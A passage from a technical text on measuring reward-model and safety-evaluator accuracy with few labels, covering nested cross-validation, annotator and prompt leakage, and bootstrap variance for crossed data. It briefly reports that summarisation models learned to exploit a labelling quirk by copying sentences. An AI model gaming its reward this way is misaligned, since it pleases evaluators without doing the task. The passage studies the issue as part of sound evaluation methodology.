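The usual standard error ignores a₂ and a₃, so intervals based on it are too narrow. In one simulation, Bates and colleagues generated 90 examples with 1,000 features each, only four of which affected the label. The best possible classifier would have been wrong 20% of the time. They fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, ran ten-fold cross-validation, and calculated an ordinary 90% interval. Over 1,000 repetitions, the intervals missed the true error 31% of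 the time instead of the intended 10%.

The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be √2.65, or about 1.6, times as wide. With 90 examples, an average correlation of 0.02 between errors is enough to produce that factor.

Their remedy is a form of nested cross-validation, which repeatedly compares a cross-validation estimate with fresh data. (The same name also refers to a procedure for choosing between models.) For the running example with ten folds, it works like this:

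1. Divide the 400 labels at random into ten folds of 40, and set one fold aside.
2. Run nine-fold cross-validation on the other 360 labels. Each inner model trains on 320 labels and predicts 40. Call the average error ē_in.
3. Train one model on all 360 labels and test it on the reserved fold. Call its average error ē_out.
4. Record a = (ē_in − ē_out)². Also record b, the variance of the 40 errors in the reserved fold divided by 40.
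5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each of the other folds in reserve, then reshuffle and start again, about 200 times in all.
6. Subtract the average b from the average a. The result estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation.

ē_in and ē_out differ both because the cross-validation estimate is imperfect and because a test on 40 labels is noisy. Since b measures the noise from the test, subtracting it leaves the part of the difference due to the cross-validation estimate.

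For example, suppose the two averages typically differ by 8.2 points, so the average a is 0.0067. With an error rate of 30%, b is about 0.21/40 = 0.00525, and the difference is 0.00145. This applies to 360 labels, so Bates and colleagues multiply it by 9/10 to adjust it to 400. The square root is 3.6 points, about 1.6 times the usual standard error of 2.3. They keep the result between the usual standard error and √10 times that figure, which here is 7.2 points. They centre the interval on the average of the inner errors, minus the correction for training size described above.

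The table gives some of their results for the error of the fitted model. All intervals were supposed to miss 10% of the time.

| Data | Examples | Usual intervals missed | Nested intervals missed | Width of nested intervals relative to usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 20 features | 100 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Simulated, 1,000 features | 90 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Simulated, 1,000 features | 200 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
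| Crime rates of US communities | 50 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Crime rates of US communities | 100 | 17% | 9% | 1.46 |

Nested intervals were clearly better in every row, though they still missed too often with 50 examples. The usual intervals improve with more examples per feature and with a stronger penalty on large coefficients. In a linear model with 20 features, they had poor coverage until about 400 examples. It is hard to say how many examples a reward model would need, because it has billions of adjustable weights and perhaps a few hundred labels, but pretraining and short training runs limit how far those weights move. A team with 400 labels therefore can't assume that the usual intervals have adequate coverage.

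The main objection to nested cross-validation is the amount of computation it takes. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (Cao and Stringer, 2026) gives the number of model fits as LK(K + 1)/2 for K folds and L repetitions, once duplicates are removed. (Leaving out folds 3 and 7 gives the same training set whichever is held out first.) Ten folds and 200 repetitions take 11,000 fits, against ten for ordinary cross-validation. Bates and colleagues needed about ten seconds for a logistic regression, but if each fit is a ten-minute fine-tuning run, 11,000 fits take 76 days on one machine.

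Cao and Stringer reduce the cost to a single fit for ridge regression and related methods with squared error. They build on an identity for leave-one-out cross-validation:

held-out error for example i = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − hᵢᵢ),

where ŷᵢ is the prediction of the model fitted to all the data, and hᵢᵢ is the influence of example i on its own prediction. The identity extends to whole folds, and to the pairs of folds that the nested procedure leaves out. It has no exact counterpart for the log loss of a reward model. Nested cross-validation is therefore most practical for small models, such as a linear classifier on top of a language model's fixed internal representations.

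The procedure also requires independent examples. With only ten annotators, it would need grouped folds to capture the uncertainty about new ones.

### Why leave-one-out can go wrong

Leave-one-out cross-validation almost eliminates the training-size bias, which is useful with a small dataset. However, Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) show in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* that no number of folds is best for every learning method. More folds are better when a model changes a lot after losing a few examples, but fewer are better when it changes little, because the covariance between folds then dominates.

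They illustrate the second case with a classifier that ignores the input and always predicts the more common training label. Suppose its 400 training labels are coin flips, so its true accuracy is 50%. If exactly 200 labels are positive, removing a positive one leaves 199 positive and 200 negative, so the classifier predicts "negative". Removing a negative one has the opposite effect. Every held-out prediction is therefore wrong, and the leave-one-out accuracy is 0%. With 201 positive labels, it is 50.25%.

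An exact tie occurs in about 4% of samples, which is enough to give leave-one-out a typical (root mean square) error of about 10 points, compared with 2.5 points for a test on 400 fresh labels. Nachum and colleagues prove that three folds are enough to reduce the mean squared error to the order of 1/n, the same as for a fresh test set of n examples. They also prove that, for any method that minimises training error, the worst-case mean squared error of k-fold cross-validation is at least of order √k/n. The constants in these rates are unknown, so a team can't use them to choose between five folds and ten.

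Real classifiers show a milder form of the same problem. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) traces it to the average label in the training data. For example, a safety evaluator's dataset might have 400 labels, of which 100 are "harmful". The harmful share of the training data is then 99/399 (24.8%) when the held-out label is "harmful" and 100/399 (25.1%) when it is "harmless". The difference is always 1/(n − 1), and the training average always shifts away from the held-out label.

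A difference of a quarter of a percentage point hardly affects most measures, but it can badly distort the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It depends only on the order of the scores, and is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. A dummy model that ignores the input and predicts the negative of the training average gives every harmful example −0.248 and every harmless one −0.251, so its AUC is 1.

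Ordinary models make the opposite mistake. When the data contain little signal, they predict close to the training average, which is slightly lower when the held-out example is harmful. Austin and colleagues tested this on random features and labels, where the AUC should be 0.5. Under leave-one-out, logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients averaged 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, whose predictions stayed less close to the average, scored 0.48.

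Larger folds reduce the effect but do not remove it. With 250 to 300 examples and evenly balanced labels, the dummy model had an AUC of 0.76 when four examples were held out at a time. Its AUC still averaged 0.55 across different label balances when the folds contained 100 examples.

They correct this by also dropping a random training example with the opposite label to the held-out one. For the safety evaluator, every training set then contains 99 harmful and 299 harmless examples. On random data, this brought the AUC of logistic regression back to about 0.5.

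Across 49 public datasets, rebalancing raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Several datasets had an AUC of 0 under ordinary leave-one-out, and none fell below 0.4 after rebalancing. The gains were much smaller for published medical models that already worked reasonably well. AUC rose from 0.692 to 0.697 for a model predicting premature birth, and from 0.817 to 0.833 for one predicting side effects of cancer treatment. The correction matters most when a model has learned little, which is common with a few hundred labels.

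Stratified folds, which all contain the same proportion of each label, also solve the problem if the number of examples with each label divides evenly among the folds. In the example, ten folds with 10 harmful and 30 harmless labels each would work. A Bradley–Terry reward model should largely avoid this bias, since it has no constant term to capture how often the first response wins.

### Error bars in practice, and repeated splits

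*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) compared cross-validated accuracy with true accuracy in brain imaging, where datasets are equally small. The median sample size across 642 studies was 89. On real brain data, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the difference between the two accuracies were at least 10 percentage points either side of zero. Simulations with 100 independent samples and a true accuracy of 75% gave similar results. Testing a fixed model on 100 independent samples would give ±7 points, so most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 samples, and no method of splitting the data can remove that part.

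Error bars calculated the usual way, from the spread across folds, understated this uncertainty. They were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

Varoquaux also took recordings of a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the two labels in every other session, so that no classifier should have beaten 50% accuracy. He then ran almost 50 standard analysis pipelines. Their cross-validated accuracies ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but some reached 71% with only four. The samples within a session are correlated, so this experiment combines the effects of small sample size and clustering.

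Many teams repeat cross-validation with new random splits and average the results. This does help with one source of variation. The estimate depends on which examples the team happened to collect and on how it happened to divide them into folds, and R repetitions reduce only the second part:

Var(average) = Var_data + Var_split/R.

Suppose the data contribute a standard deviation of 3.6 points and the choice of split contributes 1.5 points. A single run then has a standard error of √(3.6² + 1.5²), or 3.9 points. Averaging over 50 repetitions reduces this to just over 3.6 points, and further repetitions can't bring it below 3.6. Varoquaux similarly found that error bars remained large with 50 random splits, each holding out 20% of the data. He recommends these splits over leave-one-out because their error bars were slightly narrower.

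Repetition doesn't correct the training-size bias either, since every model still learns from the same reduced number of examples. It can also lead people to underestimate the standard error. The 50 results will have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and dividing that by √50 gives 0.2 points, about one seventeenth of the real standard error.

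## Splitting data by annotator and by prompt

A random ten-fold split of the running example puts about 36 of each annotator's 40 labels in every training set. A model that can identify the annotators will therefore score better than it would with new people. This is an example of leakage, where information that helps a model in a test will be missing in use.

### How a model recognises an annotator

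A reward model normally takes only a prompt and a response as input, but some designs add an annotator ID. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) attaches anonymous IDs to the training labels so that the model can learn each person's preferences.

Demographic details can also act as an annotator ID. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict how individual annotators would judge a text. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people already in the training data, mostly because the model learned to recognise individuals. The gains were largest for annotators whose combination of the four attributes was unique in the test set, and there was no consistent gain for common combinations.

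Text that annotators wrote themselves can also identify them. For *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowdworkers. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to pick out the five most prolific writers from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, the F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 means the model found all of a writer's examples and attributed no others to that writer. On MNLI, which has far more examples and writers, the scores were below 0.5.

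Preference datasets sometimes contain such text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked their annotators to write prompts for the first versions of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A reward model scores a response together with its prompt, so it could learn a writer's taste from the style of the prompt, as in the earlier example of long and short answers.

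How a team assigns work can have the same effect. If one annotator handles all the medical prompts and likes cautious answers, the model will learn to prefer caution on medical prompts. A random split can't show whether medical prompts need cautious answers or this annotator just prefers them.

### Five strict and five lenient annotators

An extreme case shows how far the different splits can diverge. Suppose the 400 labels say whether a response is harmful, and the content of the responses is no help in predicting them. Five strict annotators each flag 32 of their 40 items (80%), and five lenient ones each flag 8 (20%). In the population, too, half of the annotators are strict and half are lenient. (Real annotators also use scales differently. *PEBS* (2026) describes the problem for scores from 0 to 100, where pooling everyone's scores gives a reward model that fits an average annotator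 who matches no real one.)

Under a random split, a model that can identify the annotators flags every item labelled by a strict annotator and none labelled by a lenient one, which matches 80% of the held-out labels. The model has no information about whether a new annotator is strict or lenient, so its expected accuracy on that annotator's labels is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%.

Leaving out one annotator at a time, the obvious remedy, gives an accuracy of 20% here. When a strict annotator is left out, the four strict and five lenient annotators in the training data have flagged 4 × 32 + 5 × 8 = 168 of 360 items. The model has no information about whether the held-out annotator is strict or lenient, so it predicts the majority label and flags nothing, which agrees with 20% of a strict annotator's labels. When a lenient annotator is left out, most training labels are flags, so the model flags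 everything and again scores 20%. This is the leave-one-out bias described earlier, with whole annotators in place of single labels.

The result depends on the panel being exactly balanced. If a team recruits its ten annotators at random from the population, the possible outcomes are:

| Split of the panel (either way round) | Chance of this panel | Accuracy when leaving out one annotator at a time |
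|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 24.6% | 20% |
| 6–4 | 41.0% | 56% |
| 7–3 | 23.4% | 62% |
| 8–2 | 8.8% | 68% |
| 9–1 | 2.0% | 74% |
| 10–0 | 0.2% | 80% |

These figures, weighted by probability, average exactly 50%, so the method is unbiased over random panels. But no single panel gives a figure within five points of the true value. A team that deliberately recruits five strict and five lenient people will get 20% every time.

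Holding out one strict and one lenient annotator as a pair solves the problem for the balanced panel. The training data then have no majority, and any constant guess scores 50% on the held-out pair. Pairing annotators at random helps only partly, because both are of the same type four times in nine, and the expected accuracy is 37%.

### Several comparisons from one prompt

Prompts leak in a similar way. Ouyang and colleagues asked their annotators to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

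Suppose an annotator ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D, and a random split holds out the comparison of A with C. The training data still contain A over B and B over C. Any scores that fit those two comparisons put A above C, so a model that fits them will predict the held-out label correctly even if it has learned only the order of these responses.

If one comparison from a ranking is held out and the rest are in the training data, the held-out result can be inferred from the others unless the two responses are neighbours in the ranking. A model that only memorises the order therefore gets every non-neighbouring pair right and guesses half of the neighbouring ones correctly. Its held-out accuracy is 75% with four responses per prompt and 89% with nine, although its accuracy on new prompts would be 50%.

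Keeping all comparisons from a prompt on the same side prevents this. Ouyang and colleagues went further and split their data by customer, so that nobody whose prompts were in the training set also had prompts in the test set. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. Both steps make sense for small datasets, in which a few templates may account for many of the prompts. (Correlated comparisons can also make a reward model overfit during training, which is why the team kept each prompt's comparisons together in one batch.)

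### Accuracy on unfamiliar annotators

Ouyang and colleagues also tested InstructGPT's reward models on unfamiliar annotators. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group with three random seeds. The models predicted the held-out annotators' preferences with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for annotators in the training set.

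Ouyang and colleagues don't say whether the 72.4% was measured on comparisons that the models had already seen. If it was, some of that accuracy is memorisation, and accuracy on new comparisons from the same annotators would be lower. The loss in accuracy from switching to new annotators would then be less than the 2.8 points between the two figures. If the comparisons were new, the loss is the full 2.8 points, so it is small in either case. They also don't explain whether the ± covers variation between seeds, between groups or between comparisons.

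The gap between random splits and splits by annotator may be larger for other teams than for OpenAI. OpenAI had about 40 annotators, who had all passed the same screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, which probably made them more alike. It is also harder for a model to memorise 40 annotators than ten. In simulations by Saeb and colleagues, this gap was widest with few people and narrowed as their number grew, because individuals became harder to identify.

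Geva and colleagues found much larger drops. They held out groups of five annotators who had each written few examples, and compared accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for all five groups tested. On the other two datasets, the change ranged from a fall of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5 (CommonsenseQA) and from a fall of 4.6 to a gain of 2.5 (MNLI). These annotators wrote the questions as well as the answers, so a new annotator also meant new questions. Holding out annotators who only judge responses would probably cause a smaller drop.

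A low score on a new annotator might only mean that the person writes hard questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a held-out annotator's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. Accuracy on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so those questions had been unfamiliar rather than hard. Accuracy on MNLI barely changed. These annotators were prolific, so even 10% of their examples meant between about 36 and 190, while an annotator in the running example gives only 40 labels in total.

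The experiments in *Beyond Demographics* are closer to safety evaluation, since the annotators judged texts that other people had written. Orlikowski and colleagues combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. When they split by text, so that the test annotators also appeared in the training data, adding an annotator ID greatly improved predictions on all five tasks. When they split by annotator, neither IDs nor demographic details gave more than a negligible improvement over the text alone, averaged over 30 training runs. An ID can't help predict the labels of an annotator who is absent from the training data, but Orlikowski and colleagues had expected demographic details to help, given the gains on familiar annotators.

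Some recent evaluations still measure only familiar annotators. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, split five datasets by item and describe the test as covering "unfamiliar annotators". By their own count, the overlap in annotators between training and test was 40% on one dataset and 85% to 92% on the other four. (The 85% belongs to DICES-350, where it is puzzling. Every annotator rated every conversation in that set, so a split by conversation should leave all of them on both sides.)

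Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) compared 15 algorithms on 46 datasets in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*. They split the data so that every annotator and every text appears in the training data at least once, which some of the algorithms require. The results therefore apply to annotators seen in training. Even for these annotators, the algorithms made larger errors on people who often disagreed with others. The number of labels a person had given made no significant difference. If this holds for new annotators too, accuracy will depend heavily on how often they disagree with others.

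Splitting by annotator cannot reveal a habit that all the annotators share. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it, since the model may have learned to exploit quirks of the labelling process. Their summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which they suspected was partly because some annotators used copying as a quick check of accuracy. If all the annotators use that shortcut, a held-out annotator will reward copying as much as the others do, so the split will show no drop in performance.

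Finding such a habit requires judges from outside the panel. When choosing the best of four responses, Ziegler and the other authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired annotators on only 38% of the sentiment items and 46% of the summaries of Reddit posts. Random guessing would give 25% agreement.

### The dispute over splitting by person

Saeb and colleagues argued for splitting by person with a small hypothetical example. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person is recorded ten times. Under a random split of the recordings, a classifier can diagnose everyone perfectly, because each speed identifies one person whose diagnosis is already in the training data. Its accuracy is about 50% for people who are not in the training data.

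*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains a set of objections and a reply. Max Little, who had reviewed the paper by Saeb et al., argued that clustered data need not be dependent. If each recording is an independent draw from a mixture of people, he argued, a random split gives training and test sets with the same distribution, as cross-validation requires. Splitting by person gives them different distributions, so the estimate is wrong. He supported this with clinical data in which successive recordings of the same person had an average correlation of only 0.06.

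He also had practical objections. Removing a person can remove an essential part of the pattern, which makes the model underfit. With few people, the estimate varies a lot. Splitting by person also doesn't remove other confounds. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a classifier can detect age instead of disease and still do well on people who weren't in its training data.

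In the same review, Varoquaux attributed the disagreement to the different purposes an estimate can serve. If a model has to work for new people, the error should be averaged over people, and each person's data should be entirely in either the training set or the test set. If the model will be used on people whose past data it already has, their identities are fixed and their data should be in both sets.

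Little's mixture model assumes that future recordings come from the same people as before, and a random split is correct for that estimand. A new annotator has a new annotator effect uₐ, which all of that person's labels share. Little's correlation of 0.06 is not evidence against such an effect, because a correlation within one person measures deviations from that person's average, and the average includes uₐ. The different distributions he objected to will also occur in use, because a new annotator will differ from the old ones.

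His point about missing patterns is stronger. If only one annotator handled medical prompts, leaving that person out removes all the medical prompts from training. The score will then underestimate performance on new annotators who judge the usual mix of topics. Assigning prompts to annotators at random prevents this, but once the data are collected, no choice of split can fix it. Splitting by annotator also gives badly wrong results for the balanced panel of strict and lenient annotators.

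Little recommended running both kinds of split and looking for a confound if they disagree. For the balanced panel, the two splits would give 80% and 20%. Neither matches the true figure of 50%, but the team could tell from the gap that its model relies on recognising people.

In their reply, Saeb and colleagues agreed that splitting by person can still be too lenient, because developers who repeatedly adjust a model to the same few people indirectly fit it to the test data. They added that a random split can be wrong even when the people stay the same, because it lets the model train on later data and be tested on earlier data. A company that keeps its ten annotators should therefore train on older labels and test on newer ones if the annotators' standards may have shifted.

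Barreto and colleagues make the same distinction between estimands for reward models. Intra-user generalisation is their term for predicting new choices by the people in the training data, and inter-user generalisation is their term for predicting anyone's choices. Each of the three estimands from the start has its own split. The last column applies to version B of the running example.

| Estimand | Split | Labels per model in version B (training / test / unused) |
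|---|---|---|
| New items, same annotators | By prompt, ten folds | 360 / 40 / 0 |
| Same items, new annotators | By annotator, ten folds | 360 / 40 / 0 |
| New items, new annotators | By both, 10 × 10 folds | 324 / 4 / 72 |

Some products will collect a few labels from each new user and adapt to them, and the test should then do the same. For example, if a held-out annotator has given 40 labels, the model could adapt to the first ten and be scored on the remaining 30.

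### Splitting by annotator and prompt at once

In version A, every annotator has different prompts, so a split by annotator also separates the prompts. In version B, if a team holds out one annotator, the other nine have still judged all 40 prompts, so the model can learn which response usually wins on each. The same texts could also appear on both sides of the annotator split that Orlikowski and colleagues used, so their result applies to new annotators but not necessarily to new texts.

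A two-way split prevents both kinds of leakage:

1. Give every annotator and every prompt an identifier. Prompts that are near-copies of each other, or come from the same template, share one.
2. Divide the annotators into folds. Separately, divide the prompts into folds.
3. Choose one annotator fold and one prompt fold. The test set consists of the labels that these annotators gave on these prompts.
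4. Train on the labels in which neither the annotator nor the prompt belongs to a chosen fold.
5. Leave out the remaining labels, which share either an annotator or a prompt with the test set.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every combination of an annotator fold and a prompt fold, then average over all the test labels.

With ten folds of each kind in version B, a test set has one annotator and four prompts, or 4 labels. The training set has nine annotators and 36 prompts, or 324 labels. The other 72 go unused: 36 are the held-out annotator's labels on training prompts, and 36 are the other annotators' labels on the held-out prompts. In general, with K_A annotator folds and K_P prompt folds of equal size, the unused share is

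1/K_A + 1/K_P − 2/(K_A K_P).

Every label still gets its turn as a test label. The price is a smaller training set and a larger number of models.

| Annotator folds × prompt folds | Models to train | Training labels | Test labels | Unused labels | Overstatement of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 324 | 4 | 72 | 0.6 |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 256 | 16 | 128 | 1.3 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 5.0 |

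The last column uses the invented learning curve from the section on cross-validation. It is only a rough guide, because the curve assumes independent labels and a two-way split also leaves fewer annotators and prompts in the training data.

If 100 models are too many, a team can pair the first annotator fold with the first prompt fold, the second with the second, and so on. That takes ten models but tests only 40 of the 400 labels.

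Putting linked annotators and prompts in the same group avoids unused labels if the annotators form separate teams that never share a prompt. In version B, shared prompts link all the annotators, so all 400 labels end up in one group and none are left for testing. Rotating annotators through small panels, as the VERA-MH study did with its six clinicians, can create similar links.

After training on the 324 labels, the team can also score the model on the unused labels, taking the held-out annotator's 36 labels on familiar prompts separately from the other annotators' 36 labels on new prompts. Averaged over all the models, these two scores estimate the other two estimands. All three figures come from the same trained models, so differences in training size can't explain the gaps between them. If accuracy is 75% for familiar annotators on new prompts but 68% for new annotators on new prompts,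 the 7-point gap reflects the annotators being new.

### The variance from few annotators

A grouped split targets the right estimand, but with ten annotators its estimate is noisy. The annotators' agreement rates in the running example have a standard deviation of 12.4 points, so a fold that holds one annotator may easily score 58% or 82% when the true average is 70%. Even for a fixed model, this variation gives the overall estimate a standard error of 3.9 points, as calculated earlier for version A.

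Training on the same few people adds further variation, because the model changes with the panel. In the example of strict and lenient annotators, the accuracy from leaving out one annotator at a time has a standard deviation of about 18 points around the true 50% over random panels.

Repeating the procedure doesn't help, since there is only one way to leave out each of ten annotators in turn. The annotators can be divided into five pairs in 945 ways, but averaging over these splits removes only the variance from the choice of split, as with any repeated cross-validation.

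Barreto and colleagues prove a bound with the same structure as the earlier variance formula for clustered labels. Take k annotators who each give m labels, and a fixed model whose loss on each label lies between 0 and 1. Let W be the average variance of the loss within an annotator, and B the variance of the average loss between annotators. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on the sample differs from the average loss in the population by no more than

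(1/3k) × [g + √(g² + 18gk(W/m + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

Again, more labels per annotator shrink only the W/m term. In the running example, W is 0.95 × 0.21 = 0.1995 and B is 0.05 × 0.21 = 0.0105. For δ = 0.05, ten annotators with 40 labels each give a bound of 29 points, which falls only to 27 points with unlimited labels from the same ten people. With 400 annotators who give one label each, the bound is 6.5 points. These bounds are much wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they hold for any distribution of the loss. Like the design effect, they show that adding annotators helps more than adding labels from each.

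A team with only ten annotators can measure how much accuracy drops on unfamiliar annotators more precisely than it can measure the accuracy itself. For each annotator, the team trains some models without any of that person's labels and others with most of them, keeping the total number of training labels the same, as Geva and colleagues did. It then tests both sets of models on the same held-out labels from that person and takes the difference in accuracy. A person who is hard to predict lowers both scores, so much of the variation between annotators cancels. If the ten differences average 6 points with a standard deviation of 8, the standard error is roughly 8/√10, or 2.5 points. This is approximate because the models share most of their training data, so their errors are correlated.

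## Bootstrap resampling of annotators and prompts

The ordinary bootstrap resamples labels individually, so it gives the running example a standard error of 2.3 points no matter how strongly the labels are correlated. A more realistic bootstrap resamples whatever would change if the team collected the data again, which may be the annotators, the items or both.

### Four ways to resample a table of scores

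Take a reward model that the team trained on other data, and write its agreement scores (1 or 0) on version B as a table with a row for each of the ten annotators and a column for each of the 40 items. The team can draw a new table in four ways:

- Labels: draw 400 cells at random with replacement, whatever their row or column.
- Annotators: draw ten rows with replacement and keep all 40 cells in each. An annotator who comes up twice contributes 80 cells.
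- Items: draw 40 columns with replacement and keep all ten cells in each.
- Annotators and items: draw ten rows, independently draw 40 columns, and take the cells where they cross. If annotator 3 comes up twice and item 17 three times, their shared cell counts six times.

The last scheme takes its name from Owen's *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap* (2007). In all four schemes, the standard error is again the standard deviation, across many draws, of the average.

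To compare the schemes, suppose annotators account for 5% of the variance in the scores, items for 30% and the residual for 65%. The total variance is 0.21, so σ²_A is 0.0105, σ²_I is 0.063 and σ²_E is 0.1365.

| Resampled unit | Variation it reproduces | Matching estimand | Correct standard error (points) | Typical bootstrap standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Independent labels only | None of the three | – | 2.3 |
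| Annotators | Annotators and residual | Same items, new annotators | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Items | Items and residual | New items, same annotators | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Annotators and items | All three | New items, new annotators | 5.4 | 5.8 |

The last column is the square root of the average bootstrap variance. Resampling labels fits none of the estimands because it treats every label as if a new annotator had judged a new item. The next two schemes give slightly low values because ten annotators, or 40 items, vary a little less around their own average than around the population average. This shortfall is largest for small panels.

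Bentley and colleagues resampled only items for their VERA-MH interval. A developer who did the same here but wanted a result for the general public would report 4.3 points instead of the correct 5.4.

Version A needs only the second scheme, because each annotator has their own items and resampling annotators therefore also resamples items. This scheme typically gives 3.7 points, compared with a correct value of 3.9. Also resampling the labels within each drawn annotator counts the variation within annotators twice and raises the figure to 4.3. McCullagh compared six schemes for data of this kind in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* and found that resampling whole clusters with their contents intact gave one of the best variance estimates for an average.

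### Owen's variance formula

Many real datasets are less tidy than either version, because some annotators do far more work than others and nobody sees every item. Owen's formula covers these cases too. For N labels, the true variance of the average is

(ν_A σ²_A + ν_B σ²_B + σ²_E)/N,

where σ²_B is the item variance, written σ²_I above. If annotator a gave n_a labels and item i received n_i, the two multipliers are

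ν_A = (1/N) Σ_a n_a² and ν_B = (1/N) Σ_i n_i².

ν_A is the average number of labels that come from the same annotator as a randomly chosen label, including the label itself. ν_B is the same average for items. In version B, ν_A is 40 and ν_B is 10, so the variance is (40 × 0.0105 + 10 × 0.063 + 0.1365)/400, or 0.00297. Its square root is 5.4 points.

An uneven workload increases ν_A. Suppose two of the annotators in version A gave 120 labels each and the other eight gave 20 each. The total is still 400, but ν_A rises from 40 to 80 and the standard error from 3.9 to 5.1 points.

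When the team resamples labels, the average bootstrap variance is only about

(σ²_A + σ²_B + σ²_E)/N.

Both multipliers have disappeared. In a newly recruited panel, an annotator with unusual tastes would shift 40 scores in the same direction. The bootstrap draws each score's annotator independently, so the annotator effects average out as if there were 400 annotators.

The missing multipliers can be very large. Owen calculated them for about 100 million Netflix film ratings and found a ν of about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. For a quantity that varied only between films, resampling single ratings would therefore understate the variance by a factor of about 56,200. The multipliers also indicate which factor most needs resampling. *Bootstrapping r-Fold Tensor Data* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) reports a ν of about 7.7 for commenters and 26,855 for links in data on 18 million Facebook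 comments. Resampling only the commenters would miss nearly all of the variation due to links.

### How conservative the pigeonhole bootstrap is

For large tables, Owen shows that the average pigeonhole variance is approximately

((ν_A + 2)σ²_A + (ν_B + 2)σ²_B + 3σ²_E)/N.

The annotator and item terms are nearly right when the multipliers are large, but the residual term counts three times. The approximation ignores terms of order one over the number of annotators, which is reasonable for the Netflix data but not for a panel of ten annotators. It would give version B a standard error of 6.3 points.

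McCullagh gives an exact formula for a complete table. With k annotators and m items, the average variance is

(1/km) × [m(k − 1)/k × σ²_A + k(m − 1)/m × σ²_B + (3km − 2k − 2m + 1)/(km) × σ²_E].

For version B, this is (36 × 0.0105 + 9.75 × 0.063 + 2.75 × 0.1365)/400, or 0.00342, and the standard error is 5.8 points. The annotator and item terms are slightly too small (36 instead of 40, and 9.75 instead of 10), while the residual term is 2.75 times as large as it should be.

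The excess comes from multiplying two random counts. A label appears W_a × W_i times in the new table, where W_a and W_i are the numbers of times its annotator and its item were drawn. Each count averages 1, but W_a² averages 1.9 and W_i² averages 1.975, so the variance of the product is 1.9 × 1.975 − 1, or about 2.75. In the ordinary bootstrap, the number of times a label appears has a variance of about 1, which is the correct weight for the residual.

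The size and direction of the pigeonhole bootstrap's error depend on how much of the variance comes from annotators and items. If neither had any effect, the correct standard error for version B would be 2.3 points, and the pigeonhole bootstrap would typically give 3.8. If items account for 30% of the variance and annotators for more than about 20%, the bootstrap's standard error is slightly too small, because resampling only ten annotators understates their contribution by more than the bootstrap overstates the residual's.

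Labels may also share a third source of variation, such as the chatbot that wrote the responses. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order*, report that resampling three factors independently can overestimate the variance by a factor of up to about seven. They still prefer this to the ordinary bootstrap, which has no similar limit on how much it can underestimate the variance.

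Humphrey and Swingley (2018), in *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, found that resampling several factors gave intervals that were too wide, so they resample only the factor with the most levels. In version B that factor is items, and resampling only items would give a standard error of 4.3 points. They cite a result that allowing for one kind of dependence is enough under the usual null hypothesis, but that result concerns tests of whether a treatment has an effect. It doesn't justify ignoring annotator effects here, because an average agreement rate contains them in full.

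Owen mentions a correction that uses the fact that the extra variance is about twice the variance from resampling labels. A team could run both bootstraps and subtract twice the label-resampling variance from the other estimate. But in version B this gives 4.9 points, which is too low because the subtraction also assumes large numbers of annotators and items.

### Why no bootstrap is exact for crossed data

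McCullagh proved that no standard resampling scheme can estimate the variance correctly for every crossed dataset, even when the table is complete and the statistic is a plain average.

The proof starts from a formula that needs no resampling. Let MS_A be 40 times the variance of the ten annotators' average scores, and MS_I ten times the variance of the 40 items' average scores. MS_E measures what is left in the cells after removing both sets of averages: the sum of the squared remainders, divided by 9 × 39. Then

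(MS_A + MS_I − MS_E)/400

is an unbiased estimate of the variance. Among estimates built from squares and products of the scores, it is the only unbiased one that doesn't depend on the order of the rows and columns.

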